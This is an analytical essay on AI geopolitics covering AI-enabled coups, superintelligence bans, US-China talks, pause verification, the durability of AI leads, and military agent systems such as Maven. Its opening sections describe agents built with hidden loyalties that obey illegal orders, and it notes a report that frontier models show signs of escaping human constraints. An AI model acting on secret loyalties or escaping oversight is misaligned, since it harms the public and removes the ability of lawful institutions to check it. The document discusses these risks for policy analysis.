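Suppose instead that the state controls its agents perfectly. That creates a different danger, according to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Even dictators need soldiers to enforce their orders and officials to run the state, and these people can refuse. If agents could do their work, whoever commanded the agents would no longer need their consent. The likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, and the danger extends to established democracies. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways it could arise:

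- Leaders could replace staff with agents that are loyal to them personally and not to the law or the institution.
- Someone could build a hidden loyalty into agents that other people then trust and deploy.
- A few people could keep the most capable agents for themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons.

The more people an illegal plan needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse and expose it. If the plan needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If agents do most of the work and the plan needs only 20 people, the chance is 82%. Long chains of agents are unreliable for the same reason, but here the unreliability protects the public. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which they don't. Soldiers may all obey because they fear each other, or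 all refuse once the first one does.

The argument has two demanding premises: that agents can replace people in the jobs on which power depends, and that they will obey illegal orders. Davidson and colleagues have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning and cyberattack. The agents now on sale aren't that capable, and they can't physically occupy a parliament building. But lesser abuses would require much less capability. An order to investigate only opposition politicians will probably leak from a tax office with 50 auditors, but if agents choose whom to audit, one person may be able to give that order by changing an instruction.

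Davidson and colleagues propose that AI companies enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable models with several independent parties. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

Some of these measures conflict with winning a race. Giving a legislature and the courts access to the best agents makes those agents harder to keep secret from foreign spies. A single national platform is easier to run than several, but it gives a plotter one system to capture. This risk makes Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans look more useful, because the government still needed a private party's consent. But a company's veto cannot replace a law, since the heads of AI companies are also possible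 plotters.

This argument also weakens the claim that a democracy must win to prevent dictatorship. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues think the fear is reasonable but reply that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States as well.

### Restraint in Washington and Beijing

These ideas have reached politics in both countries. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to outlaw superintelligence in the United States. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The bill would pause advanced AI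 development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

The definition is the bill's main weakness. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. That depends on whether the many short tasks at which the best agents already match or beat people count as a broad range. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus supports a new agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban that applies to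 one country.

The bill had not become law by early December. According to Reason, Casar in November named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would target the activity Hendrycks and Khoja consider most worth deterring, without restricting ordinary agent swarms.

In November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a November post on the forum LessWrong.

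The essay fits the view of Rendall and colleagues that China is not obviously racing towards superintelligence. They add that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia sell powerful chips to China under certain conditions. But an essay does not bind the Chinese government, and a country some months behind has its own reasons to want the leader to slow down.

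The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI safety, though neither has promised any restraint. They agreed to the talks at a May summit in Beijing and held a first dialogue in September during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States later that month, they agreed to hold the dialogue regularly, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The channel could help in a false alarm, because a government that noticed a suspicious build-up could ask about it before acting. The talks may also improve each side's intelligence about the other. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former US officials who expect to learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities.

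### What verification would have to show

Those who favour racing reply that restraint by one side simply hands the lead to the other. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this as a formula for a state's security:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

The positive number ψ measures how intense the rivalry is. If both states have a capability of 10 and ψ is 1, each scores 0. If one pauses while the other advances to 15, the state that paused falls to −5, so each has a reason to keep going and to cut any safety work that slows it down. But if both advance to 15, each scores 0 again. They have taken on more risk without becoming more secure against each other, so a pause by both looks sensible under the same formula.

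How much a state would lose by pausing alone depends on how fast its rival can catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it and needs 12 months to catch up. A short pause would therefore lose the leader less ground than the six-month gap suggests, but a pause of several years would give up the lead. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario and are not estimates of where the United States and China stand.

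Aschenbrenner proposes building a longer lead and using part of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China will not attack first, that it will then accept American terms or be defeated with acceptable losses, and that Washington will use the lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would.

Gan finds that an agreement to pause research can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. This condition becomes harder to meet over time because, in the model, compute doubles every six months even while research is paused. After two years each country has 16 times as much compute, and a follower that secretly resumed work would catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. A shorter catch-up time leaves less warning, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement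 stops being worthwhile once the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, about 19 months into the pause.

| Change to the example | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It fails from the start |

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, far longer than any of these. Limiting the growth of compute as well as research would presumably give both countries more time, but it would require more of them. In Gan's model, mutual racing remains a stable outcome even when an agreement is possible, so the two governments would still have to choose to cooperate.

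To answer the advocates of racing, inspectors would have to show that neither country has a large hidden data centre. They would also have to establish what the declared ones are doing, since the same chips can run a tax office's agents or train the next frontier model. They would have to report their findings early enough for the other side to restart its own programme, which in Gan's example means within months, and do all this without taking away secrets that help a rival. Gan's model includes the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out this security risk, so it may be too optimistic. Better algorithms will make inspection harder. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which inspectors could not count.

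Perfect verification could even cause a crisis. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that inspections would calm the early stages of a race, but that a state that saw its rival about to finish might rush out an unsafe system of its own. The paper proposes sharing the gains from winning. For agent swarms, that might mean guaranteeing the runner-up access to the best agents, on terms agreed long before anyone knows which state that will be.

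## Does an early lead last, and who holds one?

A runner-up's need for such a guarantee depends on how long the winner stays ahead and how much it gains from its agents during that time. Rough numbers help estimate both.

### What a few months are worth

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 AI models on a single scale of capability. They then estimated how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level. Their central estimate is sixfold a year. A follower whose methods are *t* months behind can therefore match the leader by using

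6^(*t*/12)

times as much compute. A six-month lead is worth about 2.4 times the compute, and a three-month lead about 1.6 times.

This assumes that both developers have the same compute, that their methods improve at the same steady rate, and that the follower learns nothing from the leader. It also assumes that a better method helps a small training run as much as a large one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains why this last assumption may be wrong. In its hypothetical example, a technique is worth a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A follower with few chips would gain little from such a technique, even if it stole it.

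The sixfold rate is also very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold, and at fiftyfold, six months would be worth a factor of seven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two- to sixfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses about 2.5-fold, mainly for the compute needed to run a model. That compute matters more to a state that already has a good model and wants thousands of agents. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reaches tenfold by also counting better chips and rising investment.

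| Estimate | Growth per year | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.5× | 1.3× | 1.6× |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2–6× | 1.2–1.6× | 1.4–2.4× |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6× | 1.6× | 2.4× |
| *From AGI to ASI*, including chips and investment | 10× | 1.8× | 3.2× |

Having 2.4 times the compute raises a model's capability by only about 0.15 points on the scale that Ho and colleagues use. That is roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both from 2025. Users noticed that improvement, but it did not change the balance of power. Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen concerned a three-year lead. At the sixfold annual rate, such a lead would be equivalent to having 216 times the compute, or about the difference in capability between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

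Extra compute may improve performance more than these numbers suggest. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some newer models keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they did in training. This favours whoever has more chips, which could be the leader or the follower.

Outsiders may also underestimate a lead because the best models are not on sale. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that in December 2026 Anthropic published scores for three unreleased models on its own capability index. The best, from November, scored 186.3, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. An internal model from September had scored 181.8, so in early December Anthropic's customers could not buy a model as good as one it had in September. Its rivals have unreleased models too, but nobody can measure a national lead properly from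 the models on sale.

A leader can also give up some of its lead. According to 机器之心, a Chinese technology outlet, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. At the sixfold rate, six weeks amount to a factor of about 1.2.

### Wider use can beat a better model

Suppose the leader's agents are 2.4 times as valuable on each task as the follower's, an assumption that favors the leader. Suppose also that the leader uses its agents in only 10% of the tasks they suit, while the follower uses its own in 30%.

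- Leader: 2.4 × 10% = 0.24
- Follower: 1 × 30% = 0.30

The follower gets a quarter more value from its agents than the leader does. To match the follower, the leader would have to use its own agents in 12.5% of suitable tasks. If the leader's agents were only 20% more valuable per task than the follower's, which seems closer to the advantage a six-month lead gives, it would have to use them in 25%.

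In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that technologies with uses almost everywhere, such as electricity or computers, bring most of their gains decades later, once ordinary firms in many industries have adopted them. Those gains go to the country with enough engineers to adapt the technology to each job. An older view holds that national power goes to the country that dominates a new industry early, while profits are highest. Before the First World War, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely.

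Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and the winners had other advantages. The United States in 1900 had far more land and people than Britain. A more serious objection is that agents could do the work of adoption themselves. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants to get the full benefit of electric motors, whereas a good enough agent could read the old manuals, rewrite the old software and fit into the existing organisation. Amodei's "geniuses" would need little help from local engineers. In that case the leader could go from 10% to 30% within months, and having the best model would decide the outcome after all. Today's agents don't seem able to do this yet, since the United Arab Emirates still needs a large training programme and a team in every ministry to introduce them.

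Adding up tasks also makes little sense when the task is a contest. If two states are looking for the same flaw in a network, the one that finds it first may get all the benefit, and having good agents in its tax offices doesn't make up for the other state's loss. Ding's theory is probably a better guide to economic growth than to espionage.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

A lead would last longer if the leader's agents sped up its research. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

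A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes surprisingly little hardware. If Britain's Sovereign AI unit spent its £500 million on about 22,000 H100s, and each ran at 40% of its rated speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, they could finish the run in a little over four months. Clancy and Naugle give a higher figure for the same chip, so this estimate is rough. Our World in Data puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, the highest estimate for any model. Britain would still lack Anthropic's methods and data, and the compute for the experiments that come before a successful run. Because of those experiments, Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" in AI research.

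In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried that small training runs would defeat agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres. Another user replied that "most" of the models need not include the strongest ones. Either way, a lead that consists mainly of knowledge is an odd basis for national strategy, because agents can add to it quickly and one researcher who changes jobs can take much of it along.

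The closest outside look at whether agents are adding to it comes from METR, an organisation that tests frontier models. Anthropic gave METR unusual access, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI itself accounted for 80% of the acceleration, as Tadepalli (2026) recounts in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli thinks that AI's share is below half, because Anthropic was probably also giving its researchers more compute. He uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

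progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If agents make researchers four times as productive and compute stays the same, research speeds up only 2.1 times. To speed it up four times, a developer must also quadruple its research compute. On this view, agents extend a lead mostly for developers that can also get more chips. This is a point in favour of American export controls, if the aim is to keep China behind.

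Anthropic's acceleration may simply be a case of a follower catching up. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on a widely used capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when models trained to reason at length arrived. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this acceleration was at OpenAI. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and its models then took the lead. If research agents were the main cause, one would expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time. It looks more as if Anthropic learned to use the same training technique a year after OpenAI did.

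Google DeepMind has given two different impressions of how much AI is speeding up its research. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI had begun to automate some parts of the work, but according to Decrypt, about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

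Both statements can be true, because an agent that finds bugs in minutes saves researchers a lot of time even if the project still has to wait for a training run to finish. Something may also have changed in six weeks, or the head of a laboratory with new models to promote may have used the phrase loosely. The October finding deserves more weight because it comes from a formal assessment of the whole research process.

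Google's example also shows that plentiful compute does not guarantee a lead. Gemini 4 Argon entered the Artificial Analysis index in ninth place, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reported that one employee blamed the company's earlier slump on its failure to prioritise coding agents while it defended its search business from ChatGPT.

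Evidence from OpenAI is also hard to interpret. METR estimates that since the start of 2026, OpenAI's models have improved at predicting text (the first stage of training) four to ten times faster than before. Gains in their measured capabilities have not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Agents could be accelerating one stage of research while the others hold back the final product. The gap between the two leading companies is small. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI's best public model scored 3 points below Anthropic's, less than the 4.7 points separating Claude Fable 5 from its successor, Fable 5.1. However, the two companies' models ran in different test settings. So far, agents speed up parts of AI research, but no company has used them to pull away from its nearest rival.

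### How a lead leaks

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and they are still some months behind. At the sixfold annual rate, a seven-month lead is equivalent to about 2.8 times the compute. American developers had more and better chips throughout, but their lead has become nothing close to a runaway advantage.

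The US government blames distillation, in which a follower gives a stronger model a very large number of tasks, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the stronger model is working as an agent, the follower can also record which tools it used, how it divided the job and when it abandoned an approach. The Next Web reported that on 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors.

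People disagree about how much of the catching up it explains. An unnamed US official told Reuters in November that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

Some evidence suggests that distillation could matter a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times more efficient. A stronger model's answers are a ready source of good data. But the experiments were tiny by frontier standards and left out reinforcement learning. If the two gains multiply, efficiency less than doubled each year, far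 short of sixfold. Much of the frontier's progress may therefore come from methods that are secret or that work only at a larger scale. Distillation gives a follower some of the benefit of those methods without revealing them.

A developer can prevent distillation by keeping its best model private. If only Anthropic's staff can use a model, for example, nobody else can distil it. But hospitals and ministries can't use it either, so the country gives up the wide adoption that Ding thinks is decisive. The developer could compromise by selling the model only to trusted customers, but that limit becomes harder to enforce as the number of customers grows.

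China, too, has begun to worry about leaks of its AI technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

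With those exemptions, the controls would do little to stop Chinese companies from publishing their methods, which is the main way foreigners learn them. But a foreign ministry that wanted a Chinese company to install a restricted model on its servers might need Beijing's permission. That would give Beijing leverage similar to what Washington already has through chips.

### The cryptography findings as a test case

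In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They worked separately, testing unreleased models, and consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. They have named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

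This is the best example so far for the view that leads matter. American companies had models good enough to find the weaknesses, and the American government learned of them before other governments did, so it could start protecting its own networks and decide which allies to tell. Britain's cybersecurity agency received a briefing, according to The Record. Most states had only public notices, which were confusing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that the National Security Agency described "a significant threat" in one notice, while three agencies reported no immediate and widespread threat in a joint notice the same day.

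However, two companies found such weaknesses within months of each other, so neither had a monopoly for long. Both are American, which makes this better evidence about rivalry between companies than between countries. But the weaknesses are in mathematics that anyone can study, and Anthropic and OpenAI themselves point out that other countries have laboratories too. Every rival also learned from the announcement that there were weaknesses to find.

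The value of the lead depends on how quickly its holder can act. If the companies made their discoveries in September 2026 and the best Chinese developers are seven months behind in this skill, those developers could find the same weaknesses in April 2027. The two companies might still be moving their less critical systems at that point, and banks and ministries will probably take longer. In that case, a seven-month lead would be too short to protect everyone, even with a warning.

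Even a short lead might do harm. Intelligence services store encrypted messages in the hope of reading them one day. If a weakness in the encryption let them do so, a state that knew of it for only a few months could still learn secrets that stay valuable for decades. Nobody outside a small group knows whether these weaknesses would allow that. In other contests too, a temporary lead can bring a permanent gain if the loser cannot take back the prize.

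### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson's *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (Forethought, 2025) argues that a country with a head start could come to dominate world output without attacking anyone. Two economies that grow at the same rate normally keep the same relative size. Very advanced AI might change this, because AI and robots could build more AI and robots. Growth would then speed up as an economy got larger, so the country that started ahead would grow faster than the others.

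A simple example shows how. Suppose that an economy of size *Y* grows by 10% × *Y* a year, so that a larger economy grows faster. The leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1. Then

*Y* after *t* years = 1 / (1/*Y*₀ − 0.1*t*)

where *Y*₀ is the starting size. After four years the leader has reached 10 and the follower 1.7. The leader's share of their combined output has risen from 67% to 86%, although the follower is on exactly the same path, five years behind.

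The result depends on growth continuing to accelerate. If shortages of energy or minerals slow the leader down, the follower catches up again. It also depends on the leader's technology not spreading abroad, and the record of Chinese and American models gives little reason to expect that. Other countries could withhold raw materials or demand a share of the gains in return for supplying them. The argument works best for AI that can run factories as well as offices, so it has little bearing on the agents now on sale. Still, a modest lead could become decisive if the leading country's output grew faster each year while its rivals' did not, and a government could watch for this.

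RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) is more agnostic. It sketches eight scenarios, some of which favour the United States and its allies and others their adversaries. Much depends on how centralised development is. One state can hope to control the results if a few well-protected projects do all the important work, but power spreads to more states and to private groups if many companies can do it. The scenarios are not forecasts and carry no probabilities. The decentralised ones look more realistic as of 2026, because several American companies are closely matched and capable open-weight models are available to anyone.

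### Who is ahead

The most useful comparison of adoption is Microsoft's, which estimated that about 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in the second half of 2025, against 28% in the United States. China's figure was lower than both, though Microsoft probably misses many users of Chinese products. The estimates cover use of any AI tool, so they are a poor substitute for the share of suitable tasks that agents perform, which nobody seems to publish for any country.

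| | United States | China | Smaller states |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | Clear lead, though it relies on Taiwan for chips | Held back by US export controls | Mostly imported or rented |
| **Models** | The strongest, with better ones unreleased | Some months behind, strong in open-weight models | Rent American models or download open-weight ones |
| **Adoption** | Moderate for the country that makes the best models | Ambitious national targets, actual use hard to measure | Very uneven, with the UAE near the top |
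| **Administrative capacity** | Great expertise, much of it in companies the government does not control | Can order adoption quickly, but officials have reason to exaggerate it | Small, well-run governments can move fast, while others lack usable records |

The United States is ahead in the first two rows, which are what most people mean by the AI race. Its administrative position is weaker, as the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic showed. Ding argued in 2023 that China is much less able to spread new technology than to invent it. Beijing's target of 70% adoption for agents and similar tools by 2027 would narrow that gap if ministries and firms actually met it.

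Smaller states cannot lead in the first two rows, but if Ding is right, they can do well in the other two, which matter more for growth. A country of ten million people with good records, trained officials and a rented model may gain more per person from agents than either great power does. That would make it richer, but it would not be able to impose its will on other countries, and the model's supplier could still cut off its access.

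### What would settle the question

The most direct way to test whether leads compound is to measure the gap between American and Chinese models, including unreleased ones, every few months. If the gap grew from seven months to twelve and then to twenty while each side's share of compute stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that they do. Outsiders cannot measure this yet. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates compute, and that it give independent evaluators access to check the figures. Similar data from one Chinese laboratory would be more useful than data from a second American one.

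Public benchmarks can help in the meantime, but they give many false alarms. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also falsely reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations without one.

If American companies restrict access to their next models and Chinese progress slows a few months later, the US official was probably right about the role of distillation. If Chinese developers keep pace, they are either getting American advances some other way or making the discoveries themselves.

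To test the role of diffusion, somebody would have to compare the same service in several countries before and after they adopt agents, for example by measuring how many days' warning each health ministry gets of a medicine shortage. If countries with last year's models and well-trained staff do as well as those with the newest models, that would support Ding's view. The cryptography findings could also provide evidence if Anthropic and OpenAI ever publish the dates of their discoveries. A gap of two weeks would suggest that a lead in such work is almost useless unless its holder acts at once, while a gap of five months would have given a government time to use it.

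## What agent systems have done for defence so far

Defence provides some evidence about what a lead in agents is worth, and it should be better evidence than benchmarks because the United States has used AI on a large scale in a war since February 2026. But most of this evidence concerns Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning platform whose oldest and most important parts are not agents. The projects built around agents are newer, and for most of them officials have announced purposes and dates but no results.

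| System | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Puts intelligence on one map and helps staff plan strikes | Fielded, used against Iran |
| GenAI.mil | Gives all personnel access to commercial models | Fielded |
| Agent Network | Turns intelligence into options for commanders | Launched in June 2026, testing promised |
| Task Force Lexington | Agents that help defend Army networks | Tested in isolation, then put to supervised work |
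| Swarm Forge | New ways of fighting, chiefly with drone swarms | Drones demonstrated |
| Thunderforge | Agents that help plan campaigns | Prototype |
| Project Griffin | Agents that respond to intruders on Army networks | Choosing contractors in October 2026 |
| ECHOTRIBBLE | Agents that attack enemy computer systems | Early development |

### The American projects

GenAI.mil has the most users but is the least informative example. *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, 2025) announced it in December 2025, with Google's Gemini as the first model. It reached 1.5 million users in six months, according to *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026). Grok and ChatGPT were added at the end of August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The user count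 shows that people have tried the service, but it doesn't distinguish an officer who used it once to shorten an email from one who runs agents all day.

Agent Network is closer to what advocates of early mastery have in mind. The Department of War launched it with its Pacific, Southern and European commands. In the Department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials promise agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options "within seconds", but do not select or strike targets on their own. They also promise rigorous testing during development and fielding, so the launch came before the evidence from those tests. No results or independent audit seem to have appeared since. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an intelligence security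 official outside the programme said that many offices were starting to deploy agents and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

Swarm Forge has demonstrated a swarm of drones rather than software agents. At Camp Blanding in Florida, a single operator commanded three types of armed drone that struck targets almost simultaneously, DefenseScoop (2026) reported in January. The Department then invited companies to a larger trial called Crucible, planned for June, according to a later DefenseScoop (2026) article. It wants complete packages of drones, software and tactics that are ready for military units within 90 days, MeriTalk reports. Neither the demonstration nor the plans for Crucible show whether software agents can plan a campaign.

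Thunderforge is meant to show that. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, gave Scale AI the prototype contract in March 2025. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office doesn't include the project in its website's list of projects and programmes, possibly just because a different office runs it. Scale proposed a contest between planning staffs, which would be the obvious test, but neither Scale nor the Department seems to have published one.

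In November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the "Super Intelligence Office". Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the office's mission and programmes stay the same.

The Department may also be losing much of its advantage to slow software approval. It wants new models in use within 30 days of release, but the armed services routinely take three to six months or longer to approve software for their networks, according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper (Courtney, 2026). A six-month wait would use up nearly all of the seven-month average lead over Chinese developers, unless the Chinese military has similar delays. Courtney adds that the services have no joint standard for testing AI. If the Air Force certifies a model that predicts engine faults, the Navy can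 repeat the testing without reading the Air Force's report.

### Maven in the Iran campaign

Project Maven began in 2017 to find objects in drone video that nobody had time to watch. Palantir, a data company, has since built it into a platform that combines many sources of intelligence. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public account. On 9 March 2026, the Pentagon's deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own place in the budget. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in the 2027 financial year.

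Every regional command already used Maven by then, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). More than 100,000 people used it by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), up from about 20,000 in May 2025. In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

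The war with Iran began on 28 February. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS calls the first-day total ten times what was possible before Maven. At the peak, users consumed about 20 billion tokens a day, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. If Maven had about 80,000 users at the time, as CSIS estimates, each used an average of 250,000 tokens a day, about as many as a heavy user of a paid commercial service.

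These figures measure activity. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what Maven had produced in the conflict, and it and Palantir both declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on the system's performance.

The best evidence of a productivity gain comes from before the war. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, but the reduction is so large that some of it is probably real. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, has a plausible explanation. He says analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the collecting, 60 people could do as much analysis as 2,000 did before.

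On that explanation, most of the credit goes to connecting databases, which does not require agents. Cameron Stanley, the Department's AI chief, also emphasises that staff used to move information by hand between eight or nine systems and now work in one. Language models came later. An unnamed official quoted by CSIS credits them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition, but without a published measurement to support the claim.

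Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, offers a small but clearer example of what language models add. During the war it put data specialists beside its operators, and they built about 33 applications in two weeks. One summarises the last 24 hours of movements and delays for the commander each morning. According to Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, this takes about 15 seconds and used to take four or five people hours. If "hours" means three, the tool saves 12 to 15 hours of work a day, or roughly two jobs. That is a useful saving, and the rest of the government could use something similar. Vincent does not report how often the summary is wrong.

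### Where the commander decides

Suppose that a satellite image shows what may be a mobile missile launcher. The public demonstrations of Maven and the plans for Agent Network suggest roughly this division of work:

1. Software marks the object on the map. An analyst confirms or rejects the label.
2. Agents collect what other sources have on the place, such as earlier sightings, nearby civilians and the position of friendly forces, and summarise it.
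3. Software ranks the aircraft and other units that could respond, by distance, time and fuel.
4. Agents draft several courses of action. The commander chooses one, asks for others or does nothing.
5. After a strike, software gathers the damage reports and proposes the next targets, which people review again.

The commander's decision in step 4 is a real safeguard against a bad option but a rather weak one against bad information, because software has already settled most of what the commander will see. If a map used in step 2 is out of date, every option in step 4 will share the mistake, so comparing them carefully won't remove it. The commander also can't choose an option that nobody listed.

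The rules leave some doubt about how much judgement the decision requires. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the January strategy neither repeats nor withdraws the Department's older preference for "meaningful human control". Two commanders could reasonably interpret the strategy differently.

### What is known about China

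Evidence on the People's Liberation Army comes mostly from research papers, patents and purchasing notices. In October 2025, Reuters reviewed hundreds of these documents and found a dozen military tenders from that year that mentioned models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The tenders show that the army wants these models, but they are much weaker evidence that units can use them well, since a tender describes what a buyer hopes to get.

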